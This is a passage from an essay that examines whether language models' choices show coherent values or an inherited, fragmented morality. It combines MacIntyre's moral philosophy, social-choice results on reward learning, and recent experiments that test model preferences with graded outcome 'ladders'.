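Some evidence suggests that models do learn how human opinions vary. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares base and post-trained models as simulators of human opinion. In most configurations, base models estimated the distribution of a group's opinions at least as well as a guess that split them evenly, so models have some knowledge of the distribution before post-training. Post-trained models generally estimated it better. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to erase a model's knowledge of the disagreement. If it imposes an ordering, it does so on the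 answers the model gives when it isn't asked to estimate a group's opinions.

### Post-training

The argument that training imposes one ordering is most exact for reward models, because developers usually fit one set of scores to many raters' comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies cases where raters differ in ways the reward model has no information about, such as who they are or which goal they had in mind. The paper calls this *hidden context*. It proves that standard reward learning then ranks answers by their Borda count, which it defines as the average probability that raters prefer an answer to the alternatives.

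The proof uses the fact that, in the best Bradley-Terry fit, each answer's predicted total of wins against the others equals its actual total. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as the actual totals. In the health-care example, A wins 65 per cent of comparisons with B and 40 per cent with C, which gives it a total, or Borda count, of 1.05. The fitted scores are about 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for C, so training an assistant towards high scores pushes it towards B.

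Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the result with a chatbot for students applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Information about the grants therefore gets a low score, although it helps the few who need it far more than it bothers the rest. A comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not by how much, and the researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

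They also tested real comparison data in which half the raters judged how helpful an answer was and half how harmless. They used a modified reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden context. The answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77 per cent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data gives each answer a single score, which hides the conflict.

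The theorem assumes unlimited data and raters who see every pair of answers equally often. If they saw A and B together much more often than they saw either with C, the fit would put A ahead of B. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites another exception. If a single rater labels each pair, reward learning follows the majority, so an answer that beats every other ranks first. That would not help here, since each of the three options loses to another.

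It is unclear how much disagreement of this kind there is to hide. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent human preferences only if they contain no Condorcet cycle, and that under mild assumptions a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of possible answers grows. But even if there is a cycle somewhere among hundreds of answers, cycles may be rare overall. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports that the early calculations, which made cycles look almost universal, assumed that every ranking was equally likely. When researchers allowed for groups of like-minded voters, or for indifference, cycles could become rare.

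There is also a gap between the theorem and the experiments on coherence. A reward model scores answers to one question at a time. The question "How should the country run health care?" can have A, B and C among its answers, so the Borda order applies. "Do you prefer A or B?" has only two answers, and with two options the Borda count is the same as majority rule. Raters who judged the three forced choices directly would favour A over B, B over C and C over A, and a reward model could learn all three preferences because they are answers to separate questions. Reward learning produces a consistent order across forced choices only if the model carries over what it learned from open questions, where A, B and C were all possible answers.

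This seems plausible for a capable model, and it would explain the trend with scale. A more capable model can learn its reward more exactly and apply it to more kinds of question, so its choices should grow more consistent even if its sources do not. Mazeika and colleagues would object that a reward model "should not be conflated with an LLM's own internal values". They think a model's utilities may neither mirror its training data nor follow simple rewards. Experiments that compare models before and after post-training provide direct evidence on whether this training shapes a model's preferences.

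### Measurement

Experimenters can also make a model's preferences look unified after training, through the way they analyse its answers. When Mazeika and colleagues fit one scale to pooled answers, they treat any departure from it as noise. If a model answered from three traditions in turn and picked B over A in 35 per cent of cases, those picks would look like noise around a preference for A.

Still, measurement alone cannot make a disordered chooser pass their test. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the three majorities predict that B beats A 52 per cent of the time and that A beats C 57 per cent of the time, but the actual figures are 35 and 40. The fitted scale therefore gets the winner wrong on two of the three pairs, far worse than GPT-4o's scale did on fresh choices. Averaging can still hide a minority ordering, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*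 warns, but the dominant ordering has to come from the model.

### Four senses of "arbitrary"

People who suspect that a model's ranking is imposed tend to call it arbitrary. Riker also called election results arbitrary. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, explains that Riker meant the result cannot reflect the true structure of the voters' preferences, since another method would have given another result. He did not mean that it was random or unpredictable. For language models, "arbitrary" has at least four meanings, and each leads to different predictions.

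A ranking may depend on *the proportions of the corpus*. In the example, moving 5 per cent of the text from patients' choice to equality reverses the order of A and B. If models' rankings are arbitrary in this sense, adding text from one tradition or removing it should shift them in a predictable direction, and models trained on similar corpora should largely agree. Any estimate depends on its data, but the amount of text a tradition has on the web reflects who writes a lot and what developers collect, neither of which has much to do with whether the tradition is right.

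The ordering may depend on the rule used to combine the sources' preferences. If so, developers who kept the same comparisons but replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with another way of scoring answers would get a model with a different ranking. The change should appear only on contested pairs. If every source prefers X to Y, both majority voting and the Borda count rank X above Y, so a list full of uncontroversial outcomes would show almost no effect.

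The ordering may differ from one training run to the next where the margins are thin. In the Borda example the order never changes, because the shares and the rule are fixed. But if developers drew 1,000 raters at random from a population split 40, 35 and 25, and each gave a full ranking, the patients' choice group would fall below a third of the sample roughly one time in seven, and A would overtake B. Random differences in how a model learns could add to this variation. Two runs should then agree on lopsided pairs and disagree on close ones.

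Finally, a ranking may have *no reason behind it that any source would accept*. In the example, B stands above A because the patients' choice tradition ranks A last and has 35 per cent of the text. Neither egalitarians nor adherents of thrift would accept this as a reason to prefer B, and adherents of patients' choice, who do prefer B, prefer it for other reasons. This is the sense closest to MacIntyre's, and it has no implications for the choices themselves. A ranking could stay the same through every change of corpus, rule and training run and still be groundless in this way. Any evidence of this would have to come from the reasons a model can give for weighing one good against another.

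No author seems to have defended imposed unification as a whole. Riker's argument concerned elections, and Siththaranjan and colleagues established the result about reward learning without making any claim about MacIntyre or the moral disorder of the corpus. An and Du (2026) extend the idea in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* by describing training loss functions in general as implicit aggregation rules, which can carry unintended value judgements. *Multiple latent orderings* comes closest in its account of the sources, describing models as trained on text by millions of authors with incompatible values. But it argues that several orderings survive inside the model and that analysts average them away, so it attributes the unification to measurement rather than training.

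### Whether people do the same

One objection is that people also form a single outlook from mixed sources. Someone may grow up with an egalitarian teacher, a libertarian uncle and a thrifty grandmother, and have settled views on health care by thirty. We do not usually say that their ranking of priorities was imposed, or that it reveals nothing about their values, and it seems unfair to say so about a model.

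MacIntyre would accept the comparison between models and people, but he thinks people's own choices between equality and liberty may well be arbitrary. If they are, consistent choices are no evidence against a fragmented morality, whether a person or a model makes them.

That answer will not persuade anyone who doubts MacIntyre about people. A better reply is that people can argue with their sources and so change what they are combining. Suppose the adherents of thrift learn that a mixed service costs less than a purely public one because some patients pay privately. Their ranking changes from C, A, B to C, B, A. Majorities now prefer B to C, C to A and B to A, so there is no cycle, and the Borda count gives the same order of B, C, A. All three rankings are now *single-peaked*, meaning that each tradition has a favourite point on the line from public to private and likes options less the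 further they are from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes moves groups towards agreement of this kind. A person who reached B this way could give a thrifty relative a reason for it, whereas a Borda count only adds up the rankings.

The philosopher Susan Hurley's work weakens the critic's appeal to Arrow's theorem. She argued that the theorem does not apply to a person weighing moral values, because a value, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way. A method for weighing values therefore need not meet Arrow's first condition, that it handle every possible combination of rankings. If she is right, people can combine conflicting values into one ordering without breaking any rule they ought to follow, and perhaps a model can too.

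The contrast with people is also sharper for a reward model than for the language model trained on it. The Borda result describes how a reward model's scores come out of raters' comparisons. The language model was also trained on the budget arguments that might change a thrifty person's mind, and it may have learned something from them about how the goods fit together. The theorem doesn't show how much of the language model's ranking comes from those arguments and how much from the Borda count, so that would have to be studied in particular models.

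## The case that ordered preferences cannot settle the question

The first two positions differ on where a model's ordering comes from, but both depend on the ordering being relevant to whether the model inherited a fragmented morality. On the third position, it isn't relevant. MacIntyre thinks modern people have lost an account of what human life is for, and with it a shared way of arguing about how to live. Someone can rank every outcome on a long list without having that account or a shared way of arguing.

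### Ranking preferences and ordering goods

MacIntyre accepts that people need to put goods in order. *MacIntyre and the Conflicts of Corporate Modernity* (Maletta, 2025) summarizes the view MacIntyre reached in his last major book, *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity* (2016). People have several roles whose goods conflict, so they must set priorities, and they do this rationally when they judge by the fulfilment of a whole life. They do well only if they act on desires "whose objects they have good reason to desire". Learning to want the right things may take years of education in families, schools and workplaces.

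MacIntyre objects to orderings that start from whatever people happen to want. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) he argues that liberalism set out to escape tradition and became one itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* places his account of liberalism's own standards in the later part of chapter 17. Gorelangton's master's thesis, *Alasdair MacIntyre's Critique of Liberalism* (2019), explains the book's contrast between two outlooks. People who care mainly about "goods of effectiveness", such as money and prestige, think the point of acting is to satisfy preferences, and they treat politics as bargaining. People who care about "goods of excellence", which they can gain only by doing some activity well, think the point is to reach a human end they share with others. Gorelangton identifies the first outlook with liberalism. In a passage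 quoted by Skillen and McCarthy in *Reason, Community and the Common Good*, MacIntyre writes that in a liberal society "no overall ordering of goods is possible", and that people there find it normal to pursue each good in its own sphere, with nothing to unify the whole.

The experiments seem to refute this, since a single scale fitted to GPT-4o's choices orders 500 outcomes from very different spheres. A defender can answer that the scale only records which of two outcomes the model picks, whereas an ordering of goods in MacIntyre's sense would explain what each good contributes to a life and why one should give way to another. People seldom have to choose between a kayak and a national carbon tax, and an experiment that forces the choice will get an answer whether or not the chooser has such an explanation.

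MacIntyre also distrusts the single scale. In a passage that First Things quotes, he compares the belief that all human goods fit on one quantitative scale to the pricing of commodities. In the paraphrase of the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, he sees rational choice theory, which tells people how to maximize the satisfaction of their preferences whatever these are, as an ideological expression of the demands of capitalism. A Commonweal essay that discusses his 2016 book paraphrases him more bluntly, saying that only "advertising executives and their ilk" try to maximize the satisfaction of their preferences. These passages suggest that he would not regard consistent preferences as a cure, though none of them shows that he expected modern people to have them.

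MacIntyre (2008) gives a reason to expect some disordered lives to look orderly. In *What More Needs to Be Said?*, a reply to critics, he describes modern people as moving between two kinds of role. As consumers, voters and job-seekers, they act on their own preferences and calculations. In families, workplaces and neighbourhoods, they have to ask how they are going to work together. Keeping these parts of life separate reduces inner conflict but also self-awareness. So a person who feels no contradiction may never have compared the different parts of their life.

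### Reasons within a tradition

The same 1988 book explains why a defender of MacIntyre would want more from a model than consistent choices. MacIntyre argues that people always reason from within some tradition, and that "there are rationalities rather than rationality". According to Gorelangton, MacIntyre thinks a tradition's members can justify its first principles by showing that they work better than the tradition's earlier attempts, without showing that every rational person would accept them. *Whose justice?*, a review in the London Review of Books, notes that MacIntyre considers both ideas of justice and practical reason, the process by which people work out what to do, relative to a tradition.

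If MacIntyre is right, judging whether a ranking is reasonable requires asking which tradition's standards apply to it. A language model has learned from texts of many traditions, and it is unclear whether the model belongs to any of them. MacIntyre discusses a person without a tradition who faces the claims of rival traditions, and says that what such a person should do "will depend upon who you are". It is hard to know what that advice would mean for a model that can write as a Thomist in one conversation and a utilitarian in the next.

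But the book also makes it harder to claim that models inherit a fragmented morality. If liberalism is a tradition with its own standards and, as Gorelangton quotes, an "overriding good" (keeping the liberal order going), then a model trained mostly on modern text may have inherited a working tradition. MacIntyre would think it a poor one, but that is a different criticism from saying that the model has only fragments.

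### Three kinds of coherence

Much of the disagreement comes from using "coherent" for three different things.

The experiments measured the coherence of rankings. For example, someone's rankings are coherent if they prefer a public health service with private practice alongside (B) to a public-only service (A), A to private practice only (C), and B to C.

*Coherence of verdicts with reasons* requires that choices follow from the reasons given for them. Suppose the same person says that only waiting times matter, and waits are longest in A, the public-only service. The ranking B, A, C is still transitive, but the stated reason would put A last. Such a mismatch does not always discredit the verdict. In a 1957 essay described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacIntyre uses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery, to argue that people can know what to do even when it goes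 against every maxim they know.

MacIntyre thinks modern people lack *coherence of reasons with an account of the human good*. His egalitarian ranks the options consistently and can support each verdict by appealing to equality, but cannot say why equality should outweigh freedom of choice, or at least cannot give an answer that a libertarian has any reason to accept. An Aristotelian would try to answer that question by asking what medicine is for and how health and freedom belong in a good life. In Gorelangton's example, a community may know what excellent farming and excellent banking are, but it needs a further shared standard to weigh a farmer's claim to honour against a banker's.

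A person may rank options coherently without having reasons that support the ranking, or may have such reasons without any view of the human good. Conversely, someone with a well-developed account of the good may leave many pairs of options unranked, because a life of farming and a life of teaching can both be good without either being better. MacIntyre admits in his 2008 reply that he has not yet explained the different ways goods may be ranked in a flourishing life. Someone who ranks fewer things may therefore be closer to what he has in mind than someone who ranks everything.

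### Why incommensurable goods leave gaps

Inherited fragmentation is more likely to produce gaps in preferences than the cycles its most natural reading predicted. A gap is a pair of options where the chooser neither prefers one nor is truly indifferent between them. A cycle requires a judgment on every pair of options in it, and no standard supplies that judgment when the goods are incommensurable.

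In the health-care example, equality ranks the options A, B, C, patients' choice ranks them B, C, A, and thrift ranks them C, A, B. Deciding each pair by majority produces a cycle. Suppose the chooser instead prefers one option to another only if all three traditions do. The traditions agree on none of the three pairs, so the chooser has three gaps. If we add an option D, a service that costs more than any of the others and treats nobody, all three traditions rank it last, and the chooser prefers A, B and C to D. This rule can never produce a cycle, because if every tradition ranks X above Y and Y above Z, every tradition ranks X above Z.

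Decision theorists have a general version of this. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for expected utility and shows that preferences must then be represented by a set of utility functions instead of a single one. Roughly, the chooser prefers X to Y when every function in the set gives X the higher expected utility. The set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. In the health-care example, it would include the purely egalitarian utility function, the purely libertarian one and all the compromises between them.

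Experimenters can mistake a gap in someone's preferences for indifference, but a small improvement to one option can distinguish the two, because it would tip an indifferent person towards that option. The philosopher Caspar Hare's argument in *Take the sugar* (2010) relies on the idea that a lack of preference is sometimes "insensitive to mild sweetening". Someone who cannot weigh equality against liberty may prefer A+ (the public-only service with slightly shorter waits) to A and still have no preference between A+ and C. Hare says this attitude can be turbulent, a kind of "tortured ambivalence".

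Hare's title refers to a puzzle about such a person, which *Hard Choices Made Harder* calls opaque sweetening. A coin toss decides which of two sealed boxes holds A and which holds C, and someone then adds a small improvement to the left-hand box, so that it holds A+ or C+. The person has no preference between A+ and C, or between C+ and A. But the left-hand box offers an even chance of A+ or C+, while the right-hand box offers an even chance of A or C, so Hare advises taking the left-hand box. A person with gaps in their preferences can therefore prefer one gamble to another without having a preference between the prizes the boxes actually hold.

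*Hard Choices Made Harder* also distinguishes ambivalence, a state of the chooser, from what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls parity, a relation between the options. Chang holds that two options can be "on a par" when neither is better and they are not equal. A language model may therefore be entirely decisive about goods that have no common measure. Its decisiveness does not settle MacIntyre's claim, which concerns the goods and the reasons people can offer for weighing them.

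### What a forced choice hides

In a forced choice, a model has to pick an option even when it doesn't rank one above the other. If it picks at random, a quarter of the triples of mutually unranked options will form cycles and the disorder will be visible in the results, but if it always falls back on the same cue, there may be no cycles.

If preferences over a finite list of outcomes have gaps but no cycles, the gaps can be filled to give a complete ranking without reversing any preference. The method is to repeatedly remove an outcome to which no remaining outcome is preferred and place it next in the ranking. Such an outcome always exists, because otherwise the preferences would contain a cycle. If A, B and C are all preferred to D but unranked against each other, the method gives six possible rankings. Fifty mutually unranked outcomes allow about 3 × 10⁶⁴. Each of these rankings has a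 utility function and would pass any test for cycles, but the chooser's actual views support none of them over the others.

This makes confidence, the average share of answers that went to the more popular option, a poor measure of completeness. A model that could not compare two outcomes, and always picked the one affecting more people, would score 100 per cent. So when larger models score higher, they may have formed more views, or they may be choosing more consistently between outcomes they cannot compare. An even split is also hard to interpret. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that is indifferent between two options, and has no bias towards the first, should give each label half of the probability. A model that cannot compare the options might do the same.

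Sweetening one option would help. Suppose a model picks A over C half the time and A+, a slightly improved A, over A 90 per cent of the time. On a Bradley-Terry scale A and C then have equal scores, so A+ should also beat C 90 per cent of the time. If it won only 55 per cent, the model's preferences could have a gap, but it could also be that A and A+ differ in a single detail, which easily decides between them, whereas A+ and C differ in so many ways that noise hides a small improvement. A better experiment would also let the model answer "equally good" or "cannot compare". A model that called A and C equally good should then choose A+ over C, while one that said it couldn't compare them need not.

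### Whether a utility function comes cheap

A related objection is that utility functions are so easy to fit that the fit doesn't mean much. *Incoherent Values?* cites Isaacs (2014), *Duty and knowledge*, for the point that such representations are easy to construct, and goes on to test models with harder variations. *Duty And Doubt* describes Isaacs's paper as one of several attempts to give a decision theory to deontologists, who hold that some acts are right or wrong for reasons other than their consequences. It adds that Isaacs does not endorse the result. So a philosopher can construct a formal representation of a moral view without believing it.

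A utility function can be fitted to any behaviour if the person fitting it can describe the outcomes as finely as they like. Someone who picks A over C on Monday and C over A on Tuesday is consistent if the day counts as part of the outcome. We could then assign a utility of 1 to everything the person chose and 0 to everything they refused. Mazeika and colleagues could not do this, because they used a fixed list of descriptions. A fixed list gets harder to fit as it grows. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair produces a ranking with no cycles three times in four with three outcomes, about 12 per cent of the time with five, and about once in ten million with ten. The near-absence of cycles among hundreds of outcomes is therefore a real finding about the model.

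But the utility function explains very little. Easwaran (2014) observes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that justifications of expected utility theory usually start from an agent's preferences rather than from given utilities. If utilities only summarize the preferences, "the model prefers A because A has more utility" just repeats that the model prefers A.

A list of a model's past choices does not predict new ones, so successful prediction adds evidence. GPT-4o's fitted utilities did predict new pairs well, but these pairs were drawn from the same 500 outcomes, each of which already had its own score. To predict choices about an outcome outside those 500, an experimenter would need to know which of its features matter to the model. Dietrich and List's *What Matters and How It Matters* (2017) shows that a very large class of moral theories can be represented by stating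 which properties of the options matter in a context and how they matter. An experimenter could estimate both from some of the outcomes and use them to predict choices about the rest. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the model's values are systematic.

Predicting a model's preferences from a set of features would still not supply a reason for weighing the features that way. With enough examples, an observer in eighteenth-century Polynesia might have learned to predict which new things people would treat as taboo, even though nobody there could explain the rules to Captain Cook's satisfaction.

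### Whether moral language was ever whole

All this assumes that MacIntyre is right about moral language. In a 2008 exchange, the philosopher Timothy Chappell asked "When was it ever otherwise?" and pointed to the assemblies of classical Athens and revolutionary France. Stephen Mulhall had already questioned whether modern moral disagreement needs any special explanation.

MacIntyre answers that modern moral conflict is peculiar because people appeal to an impersonal standard while plainly having no hope of changing their opponents' minds by rational argument. He adds that *After Virtue* should have traced this paradox to the loss of the concept of an end towards which human beings develop by nature. Without that concept, he now says, moral judgements "mimic judgments that are true or false" but only express attitudes. This correction makes the thesis clearer but harder to accept, because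 readers who doubt that human beings have a natural end have little reason to think that modern people have lost sight of one.

Jeffrey Stout, who wrote *Ethics After Babel* (1988), denies that moral language is now in ruins. In the passages Skillen and McCarthy quote, he accuses MacIntyre of treating modern society as if it were Enlightenment philosophy put into practice. Stout argues that after the wars of religion, Western societies reached a limited but real agreement to keep politics within bounds and let people disagree peacefully about the rest. Their many moral languages have different origins but "do not float in free air, and their name is not chaos", because they belong to institutions and practices such as science, art and politics. Similarly, according to a review of *After Virtue* in The New York Review of Books, accepting a plurality of principles is itself a shared ethos in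 liberal societies.

If Stout is right, the first premise of the inheritance argument is false. A model trained on modern text would learn several working moral languages and much of the know-how about when to use each, so orderly preferences would not be very surprising.

Skillen and McCarthy ask in return how Stout can approve of existing practices on any basis other than preference. The question is fair, but MacIntyre faces a version of it too. In the undergraduate thesis *Staying Grounded*, Yoston (2019) argues that MacIntyre's traditions begin with texts and authorities that nobody questions, and that their standards of justification earn trust by keeping the tradition going. Bad standards could pass that test if they kept solving problems they had caused. In that case a ranking backed by a tradition would also rest on convention, and it would be harder to say what is wrong with one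 that developers imposed. MacIntyre's best reply is that a tradition can fail by its own standards, and its members can come to see that a rival has the answer. Yoston grants that MacIntyre allows for this, though only in very rare cases.

### What should count as counterevidence

The third position can seem to protect the fragmentation thesis by removing its content. If models count as having inherited a disordered morality whether or not their preferences contain cycles, it is fair to ask what the thesis rules out.

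Defenders of the claim that models inherit a fragmented morality cannot dismiss low cycle rates as irrelevant and still count experiments that find models incoherent as evidence. Suppose they think a model with a fragmented morality has a 60 per cent chance of making disorderly choices, and a model without one has a 30 per cent chance. The chances of orderly choices are then 40 and 70 per cent, so someone who starts at even odds and sees orderly choices should lower the probability of fragmentation to about 36 per cent. Defenders can avoid this only by making the two chances equal, and then disorderly choices would not be evidence for fragmentation either.

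MacIntyre's own arguments still indicate what would count against his thesis. He claims that modern people cannot settle disputes between premises such as equality and liberty by reasoning. A defender should therefore count it as evidence against him if people on opposing sides regularly came to agree, and each could explain the change by standards they held before the argument began. Agreement reached because one side died out or lost a vote would not count. MacIntyre also claims that earlier disagreements were different in kind. If historians showed that the Athenians appealed to impersonal standards with as little hope of persuading anyone as modern people have, his claim that something was lost would fail, however disordered present morality is. Even his confidence in his own tradition is provisional. In a sentence quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that its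 adherents have reason "at least so far" to think that its encounters with rivals have confirmed it. If liberals solved a problem that had defeated Aristotelians, and could explain why the Aristotelians had failed, he would have to concede.

For language models, the strongest evidence would come from the reasons they give. A model might give equality more weight than liberty in one case and less in another, explain the difference, apply the same explanation to new cases, and change its verdict when the relevant facts changed. A defender of the fragmentation claim should accept this as evidence that the model's judgements are more than fragments, especially if egalitarians and libertarians could each accept the explanation as good by their own standards.

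Forced choices can help test whether a model has a common scale for contested goods. If its ranking of those goods responded to small improvements as a complete ranking should, and stayed the same when experimenters redescribed the options in the terms of a rival tradition, it would be hard to maintain that the model has no such scale. A defender of the fragmentation claim could still ask whether anyone has a reason to accept that scale. To find out, researchers would have to present the model's reasons to people who reject its ranking.

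## Whether the coherence survives harder tests and grows with scale

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether models' choices respond consistently to small improvements or stay the same when the wording changes. Models look much less coherent on these tests than their low cycle rates suggest, although they can also lose points on some of the tests for reasons unrelated to morality.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

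In *Incoherent Values?*, Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar ran the hardest test of improvements. They took outcomes written by Mazeika and colleagues and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions that differ in one feature. The original is step 4. The feature gets weaker from step 3 down to step 1 and stronger from step 5 up to step 7, so step 7 is the best version. One example in their instructions for writing ladders is a generator that goes from poor quality to excellent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted 146 ladders, and the researchers kept the 100 that passed an audit by OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

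The researchers compared every step with the same 30 statements on other topics. They gave each model each comparison 20 times, ten times with each option first, and recorded how often it chose the ladder's step. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for 3,000 curves per model. If a model's values are coherent, a curve should never fall as the steps improve, a condition the researchers call strict monotonicity.

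Suppose a model picks steps 1 to 7 over some statement 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent of the time, respectively. This curve passes. If the fifth figure were 48 instead of 65, the curve would fail, because the model would pick step 5 less often than step 4.

A fall like this conflicts with the model's other choices, since models nearly always prefer step 5 to step 4 when comparing them directly. If step 4 beats the statement 60 per cent of the time and step 5 beats it only 40 per cent of the time, the model's preferences form a cycle, with step 5 over step 4, step 4 over the statement, and the statement over step 5. A fall from 90 to 80 per cent also fails the test but creates no cycle, because both steps still beat the statement.

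The researchers tested 16 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. On average, 59.5 per cent of curves passed, with a range from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time, so the failures don't come from confusion about which version is better. The table lists 11 of the configurations, and its last column gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

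| Configuration | Better step chosen in direct comparisons | Curves that never fall | Curves with an upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, reasoning | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
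| GPT-5.4 nano | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| Ministral 3B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| GLM-4.5 base model | not reported | 10.1% | 87.4% |

The models clearly responded to the ladders. In 95 per cent of model and ladder combinations, knowing the step helped to predict held-out choices. The researchers conclude that models react to a feature in roughly the right direction without a full ordering, and they call this "inherited distributional regularity" rather than coherent valuation.

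### What a passing curve can hide

A flat curve passes because it never falls. Some flat curves are reasonable, since a model that would rather prevent a war than own any generator should reject all seven steps. But a model that ignored the ladder's feature would also produce flat curves, and so would one that always answered "A", whose seven win rates would all be 50 per cent.

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) found that some models favour the same option letter even when the options are swapped. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 trials with the options in one order and in all 20 with them reversed, which averages out to no preference between the options. When accessed through a subscription command-line tool, the model favoured the same letter in both orders on 11 of 18 dilemmas. When it could reason first, the number fell to 4.

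Flat curves seem to have affected the ladder results. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate but the lowest rate of upward trends, and the researchers remark on how flat its curves are. With reasoning on, 80.1 per cent of its curves passed and 58.0 per cent had an upward trend, so at least 22 per cent passed without one. Across the 16 configurations, the two measures correlate at about −0.54, though we would expect them to rise together if both measured coherence. A few models do well on both. With reasoning off, the assistant version of GLM-4.5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about 79 per cent on each.

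The test is also lenient about how fast a curve rises. In the passing example, step 5 beats the statement 65 per cent of the time and step 6 beats it 75 per cent. If step 6 also beats step 5 in 97 per cent of direct comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that step 6 should beat the statement about 98 per cent of the time. The curve would also break a weaker rule, *strong stochastic transitivity*, which says that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. As in the sweetening example, the slow rise could come from a gap in preferences or from noise.

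On the other hand, a single fall of any size fails a curve. A curve that falls from 50 to 48 per cent fails even though the nearest curve that never falls explains more than 99.9 per cent of it. Such tiny falls are probably rare. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into their answers, to 0, so a model gives nearly the same answer each time it is asked the same question. The 20 trials, ten for each order of the options, therefore amount to little more than two, and most win rates should be close to 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A typical fall means that the model changed its answer in at least one order, and random sampling doesn't explain it.

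The ladders may explain some of the falls. GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended feature. Only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed at every step and 22 clearly failed, and the researchers kept the 115 in between. At least 91 of the final 100 ladders therefore have some step that might also change something else, and a model could reasonably react to that. Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and also scored highest on the test, and the two may be related.

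The base model's score of 10.1 per cent needs the most caution. GLM-4.5 base was scored from the probabilities it gave to each answer, whereas the other models were scored from their actual answers. If those probabilities went directly into the curves, a drop from 0.500 to 0.499 would count as a failure, while an assistant that answered the same way at both steps would pass. The study is also inconsistent about this model. According to the supplement, the base model has a strong trend in the wrong direction, but the test that found a trend in 87.4 per cent of its curves detects only upward trends.

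### Size and reasoning

The ladder results do not show coherence growing with scale. Without reasoning, the pass rates for the three sizes of GPT-5.4 were 25.3 per cent for the smallest (nano), 54.1 for the middle one (mini) and 41.3 for the largest. With reasoning, they were 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B was at the bottom of the capability index in the 20-model replication and GPT-5.4 was at the top, yet Llama scored 60.0 per cent on ladders and GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 per cent even with reasoning.

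This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of size than it appears. Developers often make small models by *distillation*, training them to imitate a larger one. A small model may then inherit the larger model's training as well as some of its judgements, so the three sizes of GPT-5.4 can't be treated as one model at different scales. The researchers suggest that distillation may even make a model's values more coherent, but they couldn't test this. Isolating the effect of size would require models that differ only in size.

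Reasoning helped all three versions of GPT-5.4, adding 33 points for nano, 20 for mini and 17 for the largest. Nano with reasoning beat the largest version without it. Outside this family, Opus 4.6 gained only 4 points and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super gained 2, while GLM-4.5 lost 9. These results suggest that reasoning can make choices more consistent, but not that it usually matters more than size.

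### Religion and personal freedom

The ladder study's results by topic come closest to direct evidence for inherited fragmentation, and are very nearly what the inheritance argument predicts. With reasoning off, the average pass rate was 38 per cent for ladders about personal freedom, 40 per cent for religion, and 68 per cent for "life and species". With reasoning on, the figures were 39, 43 and 89 per cent. The researchers point out that the training corpus contains real disagreement about religion and personal freedom and much less about life and species. They suggest that the models are reproducing the contradictions in their sources, and call this "model fidelity" rather than failure.

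But the evidence comes from eight ladders: one about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species. Each configuration's 30 curves about religion all come from the same ladder, so one badly written step could account for most of the result. The researchers also cite GPT-5.4's improvement from 7 to 10 per cent on religion, a change from two curves to three, as a sign that reasoning helps least where models are least coherent.

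US politics has 29 ladders, more than any other topic, and American writers disagree about it at least as much as they do about personal freedom. If disagreement in the corpus caused the failures, US politics should be among the weakest topics, but religion and personal freedom scored lower. Opus 4.6 did about as badly on romance between people and AI systems as on religion, and the corpus can't contain a long-running debate about such romance.

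The researchers have not ruled out ordinary noise as an explanation for the differences between topics. They argue that noise would affect every topic equally, but a curve can only fall if the statement is close enough to the ladder's steps for the model to choose differently at different steps. If a topic's outcomes are so serious that all seven steps beat nearly every statement, its curves will be flat and will pass. A topic can therefore score well because its stakes are high, whatever the corpus contains about it.

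The selection of outcomes also left little room for moral conflict within a ladder. A ladder needs a feature that everyone would like more of, or less of, so the researchers removed outcomes without one, such as a 20 per cent rise in the number of Muslims, Hindus or Jews. They removed policies that a government either adopts or doesn't, including a wealth tax and a flat income tax. GPT-5.5 also had to agree with the order of the steps. The ladders therefore test whether the model consistently prefers an uncontested improvement.

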